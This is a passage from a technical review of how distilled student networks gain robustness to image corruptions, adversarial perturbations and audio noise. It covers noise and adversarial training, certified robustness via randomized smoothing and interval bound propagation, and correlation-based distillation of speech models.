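| Adversarial, length 0.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 90.1 | 77.5 | 63.5 |

Even the claim about categories is doubtful. The benchmark usually groups snow, frost, fog and brightness as weather, and adversarial training lowers the average over these four from 86.3% to 85.8%.

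The damage grows with the strength of the attack. At a length limit of 1, accuracy falls to 54.1% under fog and 44.0% under low contrast. The damage also grows with the severity of the corruption. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 86.7% accurate under the mildest loss of contrast, close to its accuracy on clean images, but only 55.3% accurate under the most severe. At that highest severity, the network trained on noise up to σ = 0.1 was 19.4% accurate, while an ordinary network still reached 85.7%.

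AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, avoids most of the accuracy loss under fog. It trains on both clean and attacked images but keeps separate normalization statistics for each, and it uses only the clean ones at test time. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, it was 88.2% accurate under fog and 82.9% accurate on CIFAR-10-C as a whole, but only 68.6% accurate under low contrast.

### Tuned noise and learned noise on ImageNet-C

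Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, also added Gaussian noise to half of each batch, but used full-size ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 and found that a σ of about 0.5 worked best, which is far higher than what suits CIFAR-10. Larger images may tolerate more noise because each object covers many more pixels, so the noise can average out.

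They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a small generator network that learns to confuse the classifier:

1. Feed random numbers into the generator, which turns them into noise. It processes each pixel separately, so the noise has no spatial pattern.
2. Scale the noise to a fixed length, about the same as that of the Gaussian noise.
3. Update the generator to increase the classifier's loss.
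4. Train the classifier on batches that are 50% clean, 30% disturbed by the current generator and 20% disturbed by earlier ones.
5. Start a new generator about three times per pass through the data.

The generator learns a distribution of noise rather than a perturbation for each image, so the method lies between noise training and adversarial training. A second version let neighbouring pixels influence each other within 3 × 3 blocks. The next table also includes AugMix, which trains on blends of differently altered copies of an image and uses no noise.

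| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Learned noise, separate pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Learned noise, 3 × 3 blocks | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

Training with Gaussian noise raises accuracy by ten points overall and by nearly five on corruptions other than noise, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Accuracy rises from 27% to 38% on glass blur and from 45% to 55% on pixelation, and falls by only about two points on fog. Using a generator to learn the noise adds only 0.6 points on the non-noise corruptions, where AugMix does better than either method. On these corruptions, learned noise raises accuracy by only 2.8 points for DenseNet-121 (8 million parameters), compared with 5.4 for ResNet-50 (26 million). A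 small student might therefore gain less too, though these two networks also differ in architecture.

Rusak and colleagues report that training from scratch on Gaussian noise for 120 passes gave worse results than fine-tuning for 30 to 90, which matters for anyone who has already trained a student. This is more encouraging than the older studies that Hendrycks and Dietterich reviewed. Keeping half of each batch clean may have helped, since the network continues to train on the kind of data it has already learned.

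Adversarial training does much worse on ImageNet's larger images. A published adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below an ordinary one, and its accuracy under fog was 5.8%, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model. Part of the problem is probably that the attack limit was chosen for other purposes, as Kireev and colleagues argue. But when they tuned the limit on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Adding Gaussian noise to half the training images raised it to 55.2%, though that average includes the noise corruptions.

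Robustness from noise training carried over only weakly to adversarial attacks. When Rusak and colleagues attacked their networks with an epsilon of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, accuracy was 18.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 28.1% for the one trained on Gaussian noise and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one.

### Distillation on blended images

Students can also train on mixup, which blends two training images into one:

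x̃ = λ · xᵢ + (1 − λ) · xⱼ

In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) blend images using a weight λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and give the blends to both the student and a teacher that never trained on blended images. On CIFAR, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 2, without any true labels.

On CIFAR-100, a MobileNet student with 2.6 million parameters was 79.5% accurate after ordinary training, 81.1% with mixup alone and 82.8% with distillation alone from a ConvNeXt-Large teacher. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 86.3%, a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a much weaker teacher, the combination reached 81.1%, no better than mixup alone.

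A teacher that responded linearly to blends would give an equal blend of a cat and a truck a probability of 0.5 for each class. If it answers 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the divergence from the linear answer is 0.83. Medina and colleagues measured average divergences between 1.7 and 2.6 for their four teachers, so the labels on blends are often far from linear. They conclude that near equal blends the teacher's signal is mostly confusion, because the divergence there exceeds the entropy of the teacher's output. This reasoning is shaky because they treat the divergence as one part of that entropy, and a part can't exceed the whole. But the student ended up more linear than its teacher, so it wasn't merely copying the teacher.

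They hypothesize that this linearity also makes the student more robust to smooth changes in the input. They report that Mishra and colleagues had already found that mixup-based distillation can improve robustness to corrupted data. The hypothesis is plausible for fog and low contrast, because a blend at λ = 0.6 keeps only 60% of the first image's contrast, which is somewhat like the effect of haze. Blending adds no fine grain, so there is less reason to expect it to help against Gaussian noise.

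Medina and colleagues test students on six corruptions from CIFAR-100-C, at five severities each, and score each student by its accuracy gain over a baseline student. The student taught by ConvNeXt-Large is about five points more accurate than that baseline on clean images, so a similar gain on corrupted images wouldn't show added robustness.

### What a student's training is likely to cover

Noise training has been tested directly on students. Arani and colleagues' Soft Randomization student showed the same pattern of gains and losses across corruptions as ordinary networks trained on noise, so having a teacher doesn't seem to change which corruptions noise training helps with. The expectations below for adversarial distillation rest on evidence from ordinary networks, and those for mixup rest mainly on the argument about contrast.

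| Training | Random noise | Blur, pixelation, JPEG | Fog, low contrast | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on every image | large gain | mixed | large loss | small gain |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | large gain | gain | loss, smaller on large images | small gain |
| Adversarial, weak attack | large gain on small images | gain on small images | loss | gain against weak attacks |
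| Adversarial, epsilon 8/255 | gain on small images | uneven | large loss | large gain |
| Mixup distillation | uncertain | uncertain | possible gain | uncertain |

Someone who expects grainy or compressed images should probably start by adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch, which adds little compute and has only one setting, σ. If fog or glare is likely, AugMix looks like a better starting point. The student then needs separate tests under fog and low contrast, because its average accuracy across corruptions can be good even when its accuracy on those two drops sharply. Adversarial distillation at 8/255 makes sense only if attacks are a real concern.

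## Can a student's robustness be guaranteed?

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one. Athalye and colleagues found stronger attacks that succeeded against most of the defences they examined. A certificate is stronger evidence because it is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists.

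A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For example, De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a CIFAR-10 student with 64.4% certified accuracy and 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, both at an epsilon of 2/255. Low certified accuracy doesn't show that a model is weak. That student's adversarially trained teacher reached 73.3% under AutoAttack, but within its time limit the verification program could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images tried.

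A certificate guarantees only that the model's answer won't change under perturbations within a set limit, and that answer may still be wrong. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes about 94% of pixel values by more than 2/255, so a certificate for 2/255 doesn't apply to an image with that much noise.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, called the base classifier, and outputs the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker can alter the image without changing the output.

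Suppose the base classifier outputs "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies, and the attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, so errors that were rare may become common. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible base classifier with this p is a linear one whose boundary plane is at right angles to δ. The plane lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image, and the shift brings the image closer to it. The share of "cat" votes therefore falls to no less than

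Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true whenever

|δ| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

| Length of the attacker's shift | Guaranteed share of "cat" votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
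| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 38%, so no guarantee |

This is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error. Here it holds for any network, not just linear ones, because it applies to the vote instead of the base classifier's answer on a single image. The radius limits the total length of the perturbation. If an attacker spreads a length of 0.32 evenly over a CIFAR image's 3,072 values, each value changes by only about 1.5/255.

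In practice p is unknown and has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on p, accepting a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the certified radius is still about 0.32. With 90 out of 100, the radius would be only 0.19. The sample size also limits the radius, which can't exceed about 0.95 at this noise level even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

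### Why the base classifier has to train on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but this procedure can certify the correct class only if the classifier gets more than half of the noisy copies right. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR image has a typical length of 13.9, more than 40 times the certified radius in the example. A network trained only on clean images has never encountered such noise. Arani and colleagues' cleanly distilled student, for instance, was only 42.8% accurate under the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

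Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on images with noise of the same σ that they use in the vote. Noise-aware training is a weak defence by itself, but here it supports a provable defence. Their ImageNet results show that a larger σ allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. They used a ResNet-50 as the base classifier, and an ordinary ResNet-50 is about 76% accurate on clean images.

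| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 37 at radius 1, 19 at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 12 at radius 3 |

Each radius appears next to the σ that worked best for it. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each.

### Distilling a smoothed classifier

Better training methods for the base classifier exist, but they are slow. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, measured three of them on one network and found that they took 5 to 46 times as long as ordinary training. Their alternative uses the slow method once, for a teacher, and then trains each student to match it:

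loss = |S(x + δ) − T(x + δ)|

Here δ is Gaussian noise, and the bars denote the length of the difference between the two networks' probabilities. Unlike in Soft Randomization, the teacher receives the same noisy image as the student. The teacher has learned to classify noisy images, so its response to noise is worth copying.

The teacher, a ResNet110 trained with a method called SmoothMix, was 76.89% accurate on clean images and had a certified accuracy of 57.42% at radius 0.5. The next table compares students trained with SmoothMix to students that learned from this teacher, all on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25.

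| Student | Clean, no teacher | Clean, teacher | Certified at 0.5, no teacher | Certified at 0.5, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | 75.98 | 77.57 | 53.78 | 58.31 |
| DLA | 77.72 | 77.31 | 57.69 | 58.26 |
| RegNetX | 76.48 | 77.89 | 56.36 | 59.36 |

Once the teacher was available, training with it was also about eight times faster on average. The certificates depend only on the student's votes, so they hold even if the teacher is flawed.

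*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student trained with the paper's method, KDIGA, has at least as much certified robustness as its teacher. This guarantee is of little use if the teacher can't be certified, which is usually the case for adversarially trained teachers.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a guarantee without sampling, usually against attacks that change each pixel by at most a set amount. It replaces each input value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes the resulting range for each neuron, layer by layer.

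In one example, the inputs are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and epsilon is 0.1. One layer computes a "cat" score of 2x₁ − x₂ and a "dog" score of x₁ − x₂. A ReLU then replaces negative scores with zero.

1. Compute the scores for the unperturbed inputs, which are 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog.
2. Multiply epsilon by the weights without their signs and add up. The cat score can move by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the dog score by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
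3. This gives a range of 0.5 to 1.1 for cat and 0 to 0.4 for dog.
4. Apply the ReLU to both ends of each range. Here it changes nothing.

Cat's lowest score is 0.1 above dog's highest, so no permitted perturbation changes the answer. IBP underestimates cat's lead, though, because it combines a cat score that requires x₁ = 0.5 with a dog score that requires x₁ = 0.7. The true lead is always x₁, which is at least 0.5 at this epsilon. If epsilon rises to 0.15, the computed lead is −0.15 and the certificate fails, although cat still leads by at least 0.35.

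These errors grow with every layer. More exact verifiers split the problem into cases based on whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, and bound each case separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the network's size, so researchers set a time limit per image.

Training can tighten the loose bounds. Pure IBP training minimizes the cross-entropy computed from the worst-case leads, which favours networks whose ranges stay narrow. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best published result of this kind that De Palma lists has 56.18% certified accuracy but only 68.06% clean accuracy. Newer methods combine IBP with adversarial training, and the two 2026 studies also add an adversarially trained teacher.

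### Matching the teacher's features

De Palma starts from CC-IBP, a method without a teacher. Write m(x + δ) for the correct class's leads over the other classes on an attacked image, and m_low for IBP's lower bounds on those leads. CC-IBP blends the two and computes the cross-entropy (CE) from the result. The new method, CC-Dist, adds a term for the teacher:

loss = CE((1 − α) · m(x + δ) + α · m_low) + β · Σᵢ max((loᵢ − tᵢ)², (hiᵢ − tᵢ)²)

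The tᵢ are the teacher's features for the clean image, taken just before its final layer. The values loᵢ and hiᵢ are the ends of a range for the student's matching feature. This range blends the feature's value on the attacked image with its IBP bounds in the same way. If the teacher's feature is 1.0 and the student's range runs from 0.8 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25, which comes from the farther end, 1.5. The weight α is 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so IBP matters much more at the larger epsilon.

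The teacher and student are seven-layer convolutional networks of the same design, so the experiment tests distillation but not compression. The results are percentages averaged over six runs.

| Data and epsilon | Clean, no teacher | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, no teacher | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 | 81.59 | 63.51 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 | 55.18 | 34.89 | 35.05 |
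| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 | 43.86 | 26.45 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41 | 28.62 | 13.56 | 14.12 |

The teacher improves clean accuracy by one to two and a half points in every case. It also improves certified accuracy by about half a point to a point, except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the difference is well within the variation between runs. De Palma tuned some settings on the test images, as is common in this field, so the absolute figures are probably slightly too high.

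The teacher has to be robust, even though it can't be certified. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 62.52% with an ordinarily trained teacher, 64.60% with the robust teacher and 63.50% with no teacher. Clean accuracy hardly changed (81.48% against 81.55%). These are single runs, and the one with the ordinary teacher seems to have used a smaller β, but a two-point gap is large compared with the variation in the main results. A likely reason is that an ordinary teacher's features change a lot under small perturbations, so a student that imitates them is harder to bound.

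A stronger teacher with a different architecture didn't help either. On Tiny-ImageNet, a PreActResNet18 teacher was 3.7 points more accurate than the usual teacher on clean images, but its student had 26.09% certified accuracy, compared with 27.40% for the usual teacher's student. The PreActResNet18 teacher had trained for fewer passes over the data, so the result doesn't rule out that larger teachers could help.

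### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep the teacher out of the bounds altogether. Their loss, AD-CERT, combines the soft-label term from ARD with plain IBP:

loss = (1 − α) · KL(T(x), S(x + δ)) + α · CE(m_low)

MTL-IBP, the closest method without a teacher, has the same form but trains on the true label for the attacked image. The teacher and student again share the same architecture.

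| Data and epsilon | Clean, MTL-IBP | Clean, AD-CERT | Certified, MTL-IBP | Certified, AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18 | 99.25 | 98.37 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74 | 98.85 | 93.90 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 | 79.21 | 64.41 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 | 53.69 | 35.41 | 35.84 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 | 40.06 | 27.73 | 28.19 |

Certified accuracy rises in every row, but by at most 0.7 points. The comparison is also weaker than De Palma's because the MTL-IBP figures come from an earlier benchmark. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods three times on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 35.78% and 35.05%, and MTL-IBP varied by 0.90 points between runs. The four-point gain in clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet may come more from tuning than from the teacher, since De Palma's retuned MTL-IBP reached 41.20% clean and 26.37% certified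 accuracy there without a teacher.

De Palma found that students did better copying the teacher's features than its probabilities, while Melis and colleagues found the reverse. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist at 2/255, it had 59.80% certified accuracy, against 65.20% for AD-CERT. Their CC-Dist figure is almost five points below De Palma's, although accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly the same, so their teacher or settings probably suited CC-Dist badly. In each study's best results at 2/255, AD-CERT has half a point more certified accuracy, and CC-Dist is 2.3 points more accurate on clean images.

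An ordinary teacher did less damage to AD-CERT, lowering its certified accuracy at 8/255 from 35.85% to 35.37%. IBP has half the weight in the loss at that epsilon, so the teacher has less influence. SortNet, a specialized architecture that uses no teacher, does better than either method at 8/255, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy.

### The price of a guarantee

A teacher recovers only a small part of the clean accuracy that certified training gives up. De Palma's adversarially trained teachers show what the same architecture can do without the demand for proofs:

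| CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| CC-Dist student, 2/255 | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| CC-Dist student, 8/255 | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |

At 8/255 the student loses 23 points of clean accuracy and is also less accurate under attack. Someone who only needs to withstand known attacks would therefore do better with the teacher.

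Distillation adds little to the training time on CIFAR-10. On one RTX 8000 graphics card at 2/255, CC-Dist took 4.5 hours, plus 37 minutes to train the teacher, while CC-IBP took 4.4 hours. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the teacher needs longer training, the total was about 70% higher than without a teacher. Certified training itself adds more computation than distillation does. Melis and colleagues calculate that a training step of AD-CERT takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary step with an eight-step attack, and about three times as much with a one-step attack.

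A student trained with IBP predicts with a single pass per image, like any ordinary network. Proving an answer takes much longer. De Palma's estimates for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 work out to about 11 seconds per image for CC-Dist and 7 for CC-IBP, with a limit of ten minutes. He acknowledges that this is too slow to check each input in real time. A smoothed student is slower to predict, even without a proof. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image for a vote of 100 noisy copies, and 12% of the votes were too close to give an answer. With 10,000 copies, only 1% were. A full certificate took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet and 15 on CIFAR-10.

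## Does noise-aware training help distilled speech models?

Small speech models trained on noisy audio make about a third fewer errors in noise than those trained on clean audio, though often slightly more on clean speech. Researchers state the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 0 dB they are equally powerful, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER), for which lower is better:

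WER = (substituted + missing + inserted words) / words in the correct transcript

If someone says "turn the kitchen light off" and the model writes "turn kitchen light of now", one word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra. That makes three errors for five spoken words, so the WER is 3/5, or 60%. Some papers report only relative changes, in which a fall from 20% to 15% counts as a 25% reduction.

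### Parallel clean and noisy speech

Adding noise to a clean recording by computer gives two versions with the same words. In parallel-data training, the teacher receives the clean version and the student the noisy one, much as in Soft Randomization for images. Mošner, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Noise Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition via Parallel Data*, used this method to prepare a recognizer for homes where music or a television is playing:

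1. Mix one to three clips of music or video sound into a clean recording, at an SNR between 0 and 30 dB, and simulate the echo of a room.
2. Run the teacher on the clean recording. For each short slice of sound, it gives probabilities for 3,010 senones, which are fragments of speech sounds.
3. Train the student to give the same probabilities for the noisy recording.

The table shows the relative change in WER, in percent, compared with a teacher trained on 800 hours of clean speech. Negative numbers are improvements.

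| Training on noisy speech | Clean test | Simulated noise | Noise played in a real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts, 800 hours | +0.7 | −15.2 | −4.3 |
| Teacher's labels, 800 hours | −1.9 | −17.2 | −6.8 |
| Teacher's labels, 4,800 hours | −9.5 | −26.1 | −19.6 |

With the same 800 hours, the teacher's labels improve on human transcripts by only two to three points, so most of the gain in simulated noise comes from the noisy audio itself. The teacher helps more by making transcripts unnecessary, which allowed Mošner and colleagues to use six times as much speech. Increasing the amount to 8,000 hours brought no further improvement. Their best student had relative reductions of 10.1%, 28.7% and 19.6% on the three tests, after it and its teacher were trained further on whole sentences. Those figures therefore combine the effects of noise, extra data and the teacher's labels.

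The teacher and student were identical three-layer networks of an older type, and the student started from the teacher's weights. The experiment shows that parallel data can adapt a recognizer to noise, but not how well a smaller network would perform.

### Why small speech students lose robustness

HuBERT, a speech model with 95 million parameters, learns from recordings without transcripts by predicting hidden stretches of sound. It turns speech into a sequence of feature vectors, from which a small additional network can learn a task such as transcription. DistilHuBERT, a student with 23 million parameters, keeps two of HuBERT's twelve transformer layers and learns to predict the features in the teacher's layers 4, 8 and 12.

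*Improving Generalizability of Distilled Self-Supervised Speech Processing Models Under Distorted Settings* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of adding noise, echo and other distortions to this distillation. The task networks were trained only on clean speech. "Intent" is the percentage of spoken commands for which the model correctly identifies what the speaker wants. The unseen noise comes from a sound collection that the students had not trained on.

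| Model and distillation input | Intent, clean | Intent, unseen noise | WER, clean | WER, unseen noise | WER, real noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT teacher | 98.34 | 91.93 | 6.42 | 9.36 | 24.74 |
| Student, clean speech | 94.99 | 72.50 | 13.37 | 24.27 | 46.62 |
| Student, noise on student's side only | 94.17 | 89.61 | 13.96 | 16.69 | 38.15 |
| Student, different noise for each | 95.91 | 90.77 | 14.33 | 17.18 | 39.13 |
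| Student, same noise for both | 94.62 | 80.33 | 13.77 | 19.83 | 41.30 |

The cleanly distilled student is nearly as good as HuBERT at identifying intent in clean speech, but noise lowers its accuracy by 22 points and HuBERT's by only 6. HuBERT's own training speech had no added noise either, so its advantage probably comes partly from its size. Larger students also did better in a harsher test with both noise and echo, where cleanly distilled students with one, two and three layers had WERs of 62.9%, 54.5% and 51.3%. Clean distillation also doesn't show a speech student how to handle noisy input, or an image student how to handle attacked images.

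Training distilled speech models with noise recovers most of the lost accuracy on intent classification and cuts word error rate (WER) in unseen noise by about 30%, but it raises WER on clean speech by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Giving the teacher and student the same noise is much less effective, because the student can match the teacher by reproducing the effect of the noise on the teacher's features.

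The effect of noise-aware training on clean-speech accuracy seems to depend on the student's size. Huang and colleagues trained students of all three sizes with different noise for each network, using a HuBERT teacher that had extra training on distorted speech. Compared with clean distillation from the original HuBERT, clean WER rose by 0.50 points for the one-layer student and 0.33 for the two-layer student, but fell by 0.49 for the three-layer student. A very small network may have too little capacity to learn both clean and noisy speech well, but these are single runs, and the change of teacher may have helped.

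A noise-trained teacher helped mainly when the student received no noise, lowering the two-layer student's WER in unseen noise from 24.27% to 21.80%. When the student also received noise, WER fell only from 16.69% to 16.38%. Huang and colleagues also tried penalizing the student whenever a second network could identify the distortion from the student's features, which brought a similarly small improvement, to 16.45%.

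### Matching correlations instead of values

Later methods changed the training loss. Guimarães, Avila and colleagues (2023), in *RobustDistiller*, added a second training task, reconstructing the clean recording from the student's features. Ritter-Gutierrez, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Robust Distillation of Self-Supervised Speech Models via Correlation Metrics*, instead replaced most of DistilHuBERT's loss. The ordinary loss penalizes differences between the student's and teacher's feature values. The new one mainly penalizes a student feature that doesn't rise and fall together with the teacher's matching feature across a batch of recordings:

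loss = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ₁ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ² + λ₂ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ² + cosine term

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the student's feature i and the teacher's feature j, and Sᵢⱼ is the correlation between the student's features i and j. The loss is smallest when each student feature follows its counterpart in the teacher and is uncorrelated with the student's other features. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are only 0.00005 and 0.000005, partly because each of the 768 features has 767 others to correlate with. The cosine term comes from the ordinary loss and compares the direction of the feature vectors.

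All students in the next table trained on 100 hours of speech. For the noisy runs, Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues mixed in noise at 10 to 20 dB and also applied echo, pitch shifts and filters that remove a band of frequencies. They tested with background noise from a separate collection, CHiME-3.

| Distillation input | Loss | Intent, clean | Intent, noisy | WER, clean | WER, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
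| Clean | ordinary | 91.20 | 66.71 | 15.83 | 29.65 |
| Noise on student's side only | ordinary | 92.43 | 86.59 | 16.37 | 19.84 |
| Noise on student's side only | correlation | 95.73 | 91.25 | 15.62 | 18.78 |
| Different noise for each | ordinary | 93.03 | 89.29 | 16.98 | 20.47 |
| Different noise for each | correlation | 96.61 | 94.06 | 15.35 | 18.18 |

Adding noise to the student's input reduces noisy WER by nearly ten points, and changing the loss lowers it by another one or two. The correlation loss also keeps noise training from hurting accuracy on clean speech, where its students make slightly fewer errors than the student distilled without noise. In keyword spotting, the student distilled without noise was already 90.29% accurate on noisy input, and the best student reached 94.38%.

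The best student classifies intent in noise more accurately than its teacher, HuBERT, which scores 90.96%. But it transcribes noisy speech far less accurately, with a WER of 18.18% against HuBERT's 8.58%. The student makes more transcription errors on clean speech than HuBERT makes in noise, so compression raises its error rate much more than this noise does.

### A corrected explanation

The 2023 paper attributed the student's robustness to noise to the S term, which makes the student's features independent of each other. *What Actually Makes Correlation-Based SSL Distillation Noise-Robust?* (Ritter-Gutierrez, Chen and Chng, October 2026), by the same first author, argues instead that the student learns to suppress noise because of the Cᵢᵢ term, which ties each student feature to the teacher's.

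Suppose a teacher feature is the sum of a speech part s and a noise part n_T, and the student's matching feature is s + n_S. If the two noises are independent, the correlation between the features is

ρ = Var(s) / (√(Var(s) + Var(n_S)) · √(Var(s) + Var(n_T)))

The teacher doesn't change during training, so the student can raise ρ only by reducing its own noise. For example, if the speech has a variance of 1 and the teacher's noise has a variance of 0.5, a student with a noise variance of 1 has a correlation of 0.58 with the teacher, and a student with no noise has a correlation of 0.82. If both networks receive the same noise, however, the loss favours copying it, because a student that copies the noise exactly has a correlation of 1, while one that removes it still has 0.82.

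Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on the student's features to identify which of four kinds of noise or echo a recording contained. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and lower accuracy means the features reveal less about the noise.

| Student's training | Noise type identified, % |
|---|---|
| Clean speech, ordinary loss | 96.88 |
| Different noise for each, ordinary loss | 76.98 |
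| Different noise for each, correlation loss without the S term | 55.02 |
| Different noise for each, full correlation loss | 55.55 |
| Same noise for both, full correlation loss | 95.38 |

The S term makes almost no difference to this score, and giving both networks the same noise removes the effect, as the formula predicts. Compared with the ordinary loss, the full correlation loss made Gaussian noise 35 points harder to identify, but CHiME-3 noise only 9 points and echo only 8. Echo isn't an independent sound added to the speech, so the formula doesn't cover it.

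This is good evidence about which term removes traces of noise from the features. It is weaker evidence about which term helps the student work in noise, because the task results look rather different:

| Loss, different noise for each | Intent, clean | Intent, noisy | WER, clean | WER, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.03 | 89.29 | 16.98 | 20.47 |
| Correlation without the S term | 95.60 | 90.83 | 16.40 | 20.83 |
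| Full correlation | 96.61 | 94.06 | 15.35 | 18.18 |

Without the S term, noise lowers intent accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary loss and 2.6 for the full correlation loss, and WER on noisy speech is no better than with the ordinary loss. Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues found that the S term had a statistically significant effect on intent accuracy but not on WER. They advise using the C term for noise robustness and the S term for clean accuracy, but on these results the S term is worth keeping even if only noisy speech matters. It probably helps because the task network is simple and works better with independent features, whether the speech is clean or noisy.

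### Does a noise-sensitive teacher make a better student?

The 2023 paper also tried HuBERT+, a HuBERT teacher trained further on noisy speech. With the correlation loss and different noise for each network, its student did slightly worse in noise than the ordinary HuBERT's student on intent (93.04% against 94.06%) and keyword spotting (93.83% against 94.38%). The 2026 paper attributes this to the teacher's noise variance. A noise-sensitive teacher has a larger Var(n_T), which supposedly makes ρ more sensitive to the student's noise and so pushes the student harder to suppress that noise.

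The formula implies the opposite about ρ itself, which becomes less sensitive to the student's noise as the teacher's noise grows. But the loss squares the distance of ρ from 1, and the gradient of (1 − ρ)² with respect to the student's noise variance is

ρ(1 − ρ) / (Var(s) + Var(n_S))

The gradient is largest at ρ = ½. While ρ is above ½, a noisier teacher lowers ρ and increases the gradient. For example, with a speech variance of 1 and a student noise variance of 0.5, raising the teacher's noise variance from 0 to 0.5 increases the gradient from 0.10 to 0.15. Once ρ falls below ½, more teacher noise reduces the gradient.

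The explanation can be corrected, but there is little evidence that teacher noise matters. When the teacher received clean speech, the noise type could be identified from the student's features 56.30% of the time, almost the same as the 55.55% with a noisy teacher. HuBERT+ was the better teacher for transcription in noise, with a WER of 17.77% against 18.18%. The safer conclusion is that a student trained with this loss doesn't need a noise-robust teacher.

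### Sounds other than speech

Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues also tested the students on music and on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. On ESC-50, CHiME-3 noise lowered the accuracy of the standard student, distilled on clean speech, from 68.24% to 52.30%. Students distilled on noisy speech lost less accuracy, falling from 67.30% to 59.40% with the ordinary loss and from 70.30% to 64.69% with the correlation loss. Robustness learned from noisy speech therefore carries over to other sounds, and most of the gain again comes from adding noise rather than from changing the loss.

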